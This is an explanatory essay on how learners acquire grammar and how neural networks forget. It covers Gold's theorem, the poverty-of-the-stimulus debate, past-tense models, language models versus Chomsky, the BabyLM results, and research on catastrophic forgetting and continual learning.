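A learner that is also told which strings are not sentences can solve the problem. It can guess the infinite language until it hears of a non-sentence, and from then on guess exactly the sentences it has heard. Gold suggested three reasons the theorem might not apply to children. Human languages might form a narrower class than linguists' formalisms allowed, children might receive corrections that nobody had noticed, or the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted.

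### The poverty of the stimulus

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended on whether a child's statement was true, not on whether it was grammatical. This made it seem unlikely that children were getting grammatical corrections that researchers had missed, and many linguists concluded that children must start with a narrow class of possible grammars, which Chomsky called universal grammar. Such a restriction can solve Gold's problem, because a learner can identify any language in a finite set from correct sentences alone. A grammar with 30 yes-or-no settings allows more than a billion combinations, but the set is still finite.

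Chomsky's own argument concerns particular rules. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a child could move either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. Both rules give "Is the man happy?" They differ for "The man who is tall is happy", where moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" Xiulin Yang and colleagues report in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026) that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children show which rule is right. Yet children consistently use the right one from about age four years and seven months.

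The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument generalises from such cases. As Millière and Buckner explain it, what children hear fits many grammars, and the right one is not obviously simpler than the others. Children still settle on the right one without explicit correction, so on this argument they must have innate constraints specific to language.

Gold's theorem gives this argument only partial support. It shows that a learner needs some restriction, but the restriction need not be innate or specific to grammar. The theorem also doesn't establish how many examples of a rule are enough. Even if fewer than 0.1% of sentences show which rule for forming questions is correct, a child who hears ten million sentences could hear several thousand of them.

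### Learning to be approximately right

Gold required the learner to end up with exactly the right language, even if the speaker gave the examples in the worst possible order. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker goal, known as probably approximately correct learning. The learner sees random examples from some source and must, with high probability, make few mistakes on new examples from the same source.

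Suppose that in the infinite "ha" language, half of all sentences have one "ha", a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. A learner guesses that the language contains every string up to the longest it has heard. It never identifies the language in Gold's sense, but after 300 sentences there is a 99% chance that it has heard one with at least seven "ha"s. Its guess then covers more than 99% of new sentences.

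Accepting every string would also avoid mistakes on correct sentences, so the learner needs a reason to prefer smaller languages, which probabilities can provide. Suppose one grammar allows three sentences and another allows those three and seven more, with each grammar's sentences equally likely. If 20 sentences in a row come from the set of three, that series is about 29 billion times as probable under the smaller grammar as under the larger one, so the absence of the other seven sentences is evidence that the language doesn't include them.

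James Horning used this idea in 1969 to prove that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from correct sentences alone. Gold's theorem rules this out for context-free grammars without probabilities. Horning's proof assumes that the sentences are a random sample from the grammar itself. His method also searches through possible grammars one by one, which would take far too long in practice.

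Language models also learn to give high probabilities to their training text and do not have to identify an exact grammar, so Gold's theorem does not limit what they do. The remaining question is how much data a practical learner needs.

### The past-tense dispute

The first detailed dispute between connectionists and their critics about grammar learning was over the English past tense. Children often say "went" or "came" at first, later say "goed" or "comed" for a while, and then return to the correct forms. Since adults don't say "goed", many psychologists thought children had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely.

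In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that went through similar stages without any explicit rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with no hidden layer. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 420 verbs in total, 80% of them regular. Once training moved to the larger set, the network began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and then gradually recovered.

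Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. Their objections included:

- Strange errors. The network got about a third of new regular verbs wrong. Its past tense of "mail" was "membled" and that of "squat" was "squakt". For "jump" and "pump" it gave no usable answer.
- Loss of order. The network represented a word by its groups of three neighbouring sounds, without their positions. The words "algal" and "algalgal", from an Australian language, contain exactly the same groups, so it could not tell them apart.
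- Words that sound alike. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung", but a network that receives only sounds must treat them the same.
- Rules that no language has. The network could learn to reverse the sounds of every word as easily as to copy them.
- An artificial cause. The errors with irregular verbs appeared when the researchers suddenly raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Children's vocabularies do not change like that.

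Most of these objections concern one design, which engineers can change to preserve the order of sounds, add hidden layers and supply information about meaning. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tested a recurrent network that took in and produced sounds in sequence. It learned nearly all its training verbs and got nearly all new regular ones right, so errors like "membled" were no longer evidence that networks could not do the task.

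It was less clear that the newer networks learned as people do. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) compared the same kind of network's answers for invented verbs with people's. The network's answers changed with its random starting weights, and its average answers matched people's less well than an older rule-based model's did. Kate McCurdy and colleagues (2020) tested a network on German plurals, where no single ending covers most nouns. The network overused the most frequent ending, while people's answers varied more.

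Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language model GPT-J forms nouns from invented adjectives with "-ness" or "-ity". Where English usage varies, similarity to stored words predicted the model's choices better than rules did. This fits Rumelhart and McClelland's view of how networks generalise, but it does not show that children generalise the same way.

### What language models changed

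Full sentences were a harder test. In 1979 Pinker had warned that a learner who inferred grammar from which words appear in similar places might hear "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" and then say "must rabbits". Modern language models do not make this kind of error. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, Steven Piantadosi argued that their success undermines the case for innate grammar.

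Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take a more moderate position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They think linguists have correctly described many patterns in language, but that innate grammatical rules are no longer needed to explain how a learner could acquire them. In one of the 25 commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the child-language researcher Ben Ambridge calls language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories.

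Testing whether a language model has learned grammar requires care, because the probability it gives a sentence depends on much more than grammar. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability 64 times as high as "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical but uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". In one set of tests, GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. People produced the right verb 85% of the time.

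A model trained on Internet text may have seen many similar sentences. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always next to each other, so the rule "agree with the nearest noun" fitted the text perfectly. The networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are". This is strong evidence that a network can favour a structural rule when its data also fit a simpler one based on word order. However, the artificial text was much tidier than what children hear.

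Some commentators doubt that models have learned the full pattern. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt give the example "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?", which English speakers reject. The same restriction rules out "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and applies in several other constructions. People seem to treat these cases as one pattern, but when Howitt and colleagues trained a model on additional grammatical sentences of the "It is syntax that" kind, the model learned the restriction there and lost it in another construction.

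Results from English may not carry over to other languages either. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The models date from 2024, so later ones may do better. But children master the pattern after hearing perhaps 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion.

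The theoretical dispute is about what kind of restriction a learner needs. Futrell and Mahowald cite the success of overparameterised networks as evidence that a soft preference for simple solutions can replace a hard limit on possible grammars. Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski reply that such preferences also involve hard assumptions, including a fixed class of computable hypotheses and examples drawn independently from one source. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs some assumptions, but the ones Heinz and Rawski list don't concern nouns, verbs or clauses, so they give little support to the idea of an innate grammar.

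### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn possible and impossible human languages "with equal facility". An impossible language breaks principles thought to hold for all human languages, for instance by using word counts to decide where a word goes. If a model learns English and impossible languages equally well, its success does not explain why human languages have the form they do. Pinker and Prince's objection about reversed words was an early version of this argument.

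The essay cited a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who found that recurrent networks learned some unnatural languages about as well as natural ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, published a broader test. They trained networks with GPT-2's design on English text and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and another placed a marker exactly four tokens after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English fastest.

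Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that several of the altered languages were almost as easy to learn as English. The hardest was a random shuffle, which has no word order to learn. Another hard one used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so five-word sentences had one order and six-word sentences another. A text with sentences of 5 to 30 words would have 26 unrelated word orders, which would be difficult for almost any learner.

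Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language was harder to learn than English, and that the pattern reveals a preference for keeping related words close together, as human languages mostly do. In "big brown box", for example, the word that best predicts "box" is next to it. This preference explains why shuffling words makes a language harder to learn, but it concerns the distance between words rather than grammatical structure. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study had not compared the impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases, the contrast that matters most to Chomsky.

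Later experiments have not settled the matter:

- Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied Kallini's method to more languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. The models often did better on the impossible version of a language.
- Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) found that models learned scientific text about equally well forwards and backwards.
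- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the opposite for a small GPT-2 model. Its final error was 0.83 on English, 1.81 on reversed English, and 1.63 on a version in which negation depended on whether a count was odd or even.

An ideal predictor would have the same average error on reversed text as on normal text, because the probability of a whole text is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its words from the front or from the back. Any difference must come from the learner or the set-up, so reversal is an informative test. In the 2026 experiment, the error on English was far below 1.82, the floor for ordinary text according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The training text was therefore probably unusually simple or repetitive, which makes this result weaker evidence than the larger studies.

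The claim that models learn all languages equally well is false, since randomly shuffled languages are clearly harder for them. Chomsky's more important claim is that models do not distinguish possible from impossible languages as people do, and the evidence mostly supports it. But how people make that distinction is also less certain than the argument requires. Futrell and Mahowald describe a study in which German speakers learned real Italian rules and invented, impossible ones, such as placing a negation marker after a fixed number of units, with similar accuracy and at a similar rate. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues point out that a network around Broca's area, a brain region important for language, was less active for the impossible rules. This suggests that people processed those rules differently, perhaps as puzzles.

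Evidence from children is more favourable to Chomsky. Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport report that children who learn artificial languages with unusual patterns change them to fit patterns common in human languages. A model of human learning should therefore alter unusual languages in the same ways, not just learn them slowly. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose refining the design of networks until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then asking what the successful designs reveal about people.

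### A child's words and a model's words

A large language model learns from far more words than a child does, which is the best reason not to treat it as a model of a child. Ármannsson and colleagues put a child's input at seven to ten million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50 million words by the age of five, when children process syntax much as adults do. Wilcox and Newport put a large language model's input at 30 trillion words. At ten million words a year, a person would need three million years to hear that many.

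The training text of such a model probably contains direct evidence for even very rare rules. If its sentences average 20 words and only one in 10,000 shows which rule for forming questions is correct, the text contains 150 million examples. The model's success shows that a general learning method can find the rule in enough text. This refutes the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what a child can learn from far less data. Millière and Buckner draw the same distinction, and add that small models trained under more childlike conditions could help explain how children learn.

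The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, encourages this work by asking researchers to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Better training can thus make up for a great deal of missing data on some tests, but results on BLiMP show that it has not yet made up for all of it. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs.

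| Model or people | Words in training text | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | nearly 90% |
| People's judgements combined | | 96% |

Of the models Bazin and colleagues reviewed, including winners of the third challenge in 2025, none scored higher on BLiMP than GPT-BERT (2024), which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes how the 2025 winner with 10 million words changed which words it hid as training went on. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this kind, which adapt training to the model's own predictions, made a substantial difference. Ordering the text by hand from simple to complex had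 not helped consistently. The 2026 challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

Even these models have advantages over a child. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes through the text, so a model with a 100-million-word budget could process a billion words. A third of GPT-BERT's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that had learned from far more data. Only about a tenth of the text was speech directed at children. But children hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and get responses to what they say, all of which these models lack.

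Models do much worse on the rules at the centre of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Xiulin Yang and colleagues built a test of four such phenomena. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the question rule, such models hardly did better than chance with either 10 million or 50 million words. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children did not adopt the structural rule that children use.

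Small models sometimes learn a pattern from indirect evidence. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training text about the size of a child's language input. Their models still preferred such phrases to variants with the words in the wrong order, apparently by generalising from more common phrases such as "a few days". So the lack of direct examples does not by itself show that a rule must be innate. Each rule needs its own test, and the failure on the question rule is still important.

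This failure does not show that children have a universal grammar, since the networks might lack some more general ability. Futrell and Mahowald note that building grammatical structure into networks has made them somewhat more efficient, but most of the gap with children remains. They also point out that formal linguists have not produced a rival system that learns language as well as neural networks do. Bowers and Mitchell accept that one recent attempt to give networks a grammar-like bias did not make them much more efficient, but think the networks still lack the right innate biases.

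A network that learned the question rule from one pass through a child's input would show that innate grammar is unnecessary for that rule. To show how children learn it, the network would also have to develop as they do. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues describe a model that learned Finnish and Polish verb endings in roughly the same order as children, with one exception. The model learned the "you" form before the "I" form because the "you" form was more common in its input. Children mastered the "I" form first, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves.

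## Does new learning still erase old learning?

Children learn most things one after another, whereas researchers usually train a network on a random mixture of all its examples. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested what happens when the examples come in stages. They trained a network on the 17 addition facts that include a 1, such as 1 + 3 and 9 + 1, until it made no mistakes, and then only on the facts that include a 2. *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set, and to 30% after two passes. Yet the same kind of network learned addition successfully when training mixed all the sums together.

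McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but more gradually. In a standard memory test, they learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares people's results with those of McCloskey and Cohen's network. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their recall of the second had stopped improving. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

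### Why shared weights cause forgetting

A network with two weights and no hidden layer is enough to show the cause. Both weights start at zero. Example A has inputs 1 and 0, with a correct output of 1. Example B has inputs 1 and 1, with a correct output of −1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on A changes only the first weight, while training on B changes both by the same amount.

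| Stage | First weight | Second weight | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Train on B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Train on A again | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Train on B again | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Weights that fit both | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Learning example B erases the network's answer to example A, although weights of 1 and −2 would get both right. Nothing in B shows that A needed the first weight. Alternating training between the two solves the problem, because each round halves the remaining error on A.

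If B's inputs were 0 and 1, the two examples would use different weights, so training on one would not change the network's output for the other. But sharing weights also has an advantage. After training on A, the network already outputs 1 for B because B resembles A, and in most tasks similar inputs have similar answers.

In distributed memory, the same weights store many items. This sharing allowed networks to generalise but also made them forget, which critics saw as evidence against distributed memory. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that McCloskey and Cohen, and independently Roger Ratcliff, suspected a fundamental limit like those Minsky and Papert had found in perceptrons. French had tried to reduce the overlap between stored items by letting only a few hidden units respond strongly to each input. These networks forgot less but also generalised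 less well.

Minsky and Papert had a theorem, while these critics had only simulations, so the comparison between them goes too far. McCloskey and Cohen's network could represent all the sums at once, so the limit was in its training.

The old facts had not disappeared completely either. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set. After 40 passes through the twos, the network got only 12.5% of the ones right, but five passes of retraining raised this to 97.5%. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set of threes, though French notes that networks in later studies could not always relearn so quickly. Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the forgetting on the rigid training schedule, which is a fair criticism because the schedule bears little resemblance to how children learn arithmetic.

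### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues used the failure to explain how the brain organises memory. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient who had lost much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. HM could no longer form lasting memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the damage, but kept older ones. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

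In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then reactivates them many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each repetition changes the connections there slightly. Because the repetitions are interleaved with other experiences, the neocortex can absorb new knowledge without losing the old. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), who updated the theory, trace some of its ideas to David Marr.

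McClelland and colleagues showed in a simulation why the slow system needs this help. They trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals as swimmers that could not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning much slower but hardly disturbed what the network had learned about other animals.

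Animal experiments support the idea that memories move from one system to the other. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it. Rats with later damage did much better. If the memories had simply been fading, a longer delay should have made performance worse.

However, having two systems may not always prevent catastrophic forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8. When the delay returned to 40 seconds, they adjusted no faster than when it had changed to 8, so the earlier learning didn't seem to help. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

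### Replaying old examples and protecting weights

Engineers have copied the idea of replay. The DeepMind networks that learned to play computer games such as Space Invaders stored recent episodes and trained on them in mixed order. Dharshan Kumaran told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired this design.

Another approach protects the weights that matter most for old tasks. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each old task depends on each weight and penalises changes accordingly. In the two-weight example, the answer to A depends only on the first weight. If a strong penalty holds that weight at 1, training on B moves the second weight to −2, and both answers are right. This works as long as enough weights are free to change.

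Language models can also generate their own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a two-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, much as in 1989. They then repeated the experiment, but had a copy of the model generate examples of the old tasks before each new one. Mixing these examples into the training eliminated the forgetting.

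The method also worked on a Llama model with a billion parameters as it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages resembling its original training data. Marek and colleagues penalised changes in the model's predictions on these passages, and this almost completely prevented lower scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

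Replay cannot add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores two to four bits per parameter, so one with six million parameters can hold at most about three megabytes. After training on 20 tokens per parameter, such a model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000, any improvement in one language made it worse at the other.

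### Do larger models forget less?

In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained models forgot less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports their suggestion that larger models represent different things in directions closer to right angles. This would reduce the overlap that caused the problem in the two-weight example. Two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in a layer of 100 units, compared with 0.01 in a layer of 10,000.

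*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained models, and that longer training could remove this benefit. Pretraining had already helped in much smaller networks. French describes a 1993 study in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared after a network had trained on random samples from a well-structured domain.

Recent measurements disagree about how much scale helps:

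- *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. Making just 1% of the new training data old data reduced the loss.
- *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measures how much error rises on the old data after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The rise was 3.1 for a model with 160 million parameters and 0.10 for one with 12 billion. In the first case, the typical probability of the right token fell to about a twenty-second of its former value, and in the second it fell by about 10%.
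- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started out better, but all three had to give up similar amounts of old ability to do well on the new task.
- *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much new training a model receives for its size. The large models in *A Deafening Silence* had been trained on few new tokens per parameter, and when they were trained on more, they forgot too. The paper calls forgetting at scale "deferred rather than absent". A larger model therefore has more room for new knowledge, but enough further training can still damage what it learned before.

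### Does reinforcement learning protect old abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the type of training affected forgetting more than model size did. They taught a three-billion-parameter model mathematics, science and tool use, either by fine-tuning on worked answers or by reinforcement learning. When both methods reached similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities almost intact, while fine-tuning had often damaged them.

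Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than fine-tuning does. Suppose a network must indicate whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer when it is. If the network already answers 4 to a picture of a 4, reinforcement learning rewards that answer. Fine-tuning on examples that use 0 for every even digit forces the network to change its answer. The size of the change in answers accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network trained on this task, and 71% in language models. When they chose labels that required the least possible change, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

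Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier comparisons had often used poor settings for fine-tuning. They compared it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts with guidance from a copy of itself that has seen a worked answer. They chose the settings for each method by adding its gain on the new task to its average change on nine kinds of older ability. These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters, in percentage points:

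| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: old ability lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: old ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Law | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Choosing the fine-tuning settings by the science score alone would have raised that score by another 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points of old ability. The main remedy for forgetting was to use smaller steps. A model with 14 billion parameters behaved similarly. These results show that ordinary fine-tuning need not cause catastrophic forgetting, although self-distillation was clearly better on the law task and less sensitive to the settings.

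Most of the loss was on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell less. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at expressing it, which would resemble the quick relearning found in 1989. Joshi and colleagues do not settle whether this happened.

Average scores can also hide losses when gains elsewhere offset them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts the questions a model got right before further training and wrong afterwards. By this measure, turning a pretrained model into an assistant or reasoning model caused low to moderate forgetting, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

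### Mixed training and memory outside the weights

Developers avoid much of the problem by training a model on a broad mixture of data, as McCloskey and Cohen did when they taught their network all the sums together. But the mixing is incomplete, because pretraining often moves from general text to more code and mathematics. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that early data can also make later learning harder. Models with up to a billion parameters ended up worse at English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Some of this gap may be because the models they were compared with saw more English. Replacing 30% of the training steps with samples of the later English text reduced the gap.

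After training, a model can use new information without changing its weights, so it does not lose what the weights already store. A user can put a document in the prompt, or a program can store notes and documents, search them for relevant passages and add those to the prompt. Such memory can make a large difference, as it did when models playing the ARC-AGI-3 games could keep their earlier reasoning.

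An external store resembles the hippocampus in that it records single items at once, but it lacks the slow transfer into the weights, which happens only when developers train the model again. This matters little for a new fact, such as a changed telephone number, but more for a skill that takes a lot of practice. The Verilog training set had about 200,000 examples. At 100 tokens each, they would fill 20 million tokens, and the model would have to work through them again every time. A search could pick out a few relevant examples, but these might not teach the language as a whole.

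A deployed model thus has nearly the opposite problem to HM, who could improve with practice but not remember the practice sessions. The model can keep a perfect record of its sessions, but its weights do not improve from them. Good notes can make up for some of this, especially since current models are good at using what they read. Such notes work around catastrophic forgetting without solving the problem of how to keep updating the weights.

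Researchers call that problem continual learning, and by late 2026 they had solved it only in limited settings. Joshi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model science, tool use and law in turn without catastrophic forgetting. But they had tests of the older abilities to guide them, and found no warning sign in the training itself that could replace those tests. Neither how far the weights moved nor how the error on the new task changed distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. Joshi and colleagues also left open how to choose training settings when new tasks arrive without notice, as would happen with a model that learned from its users every day.
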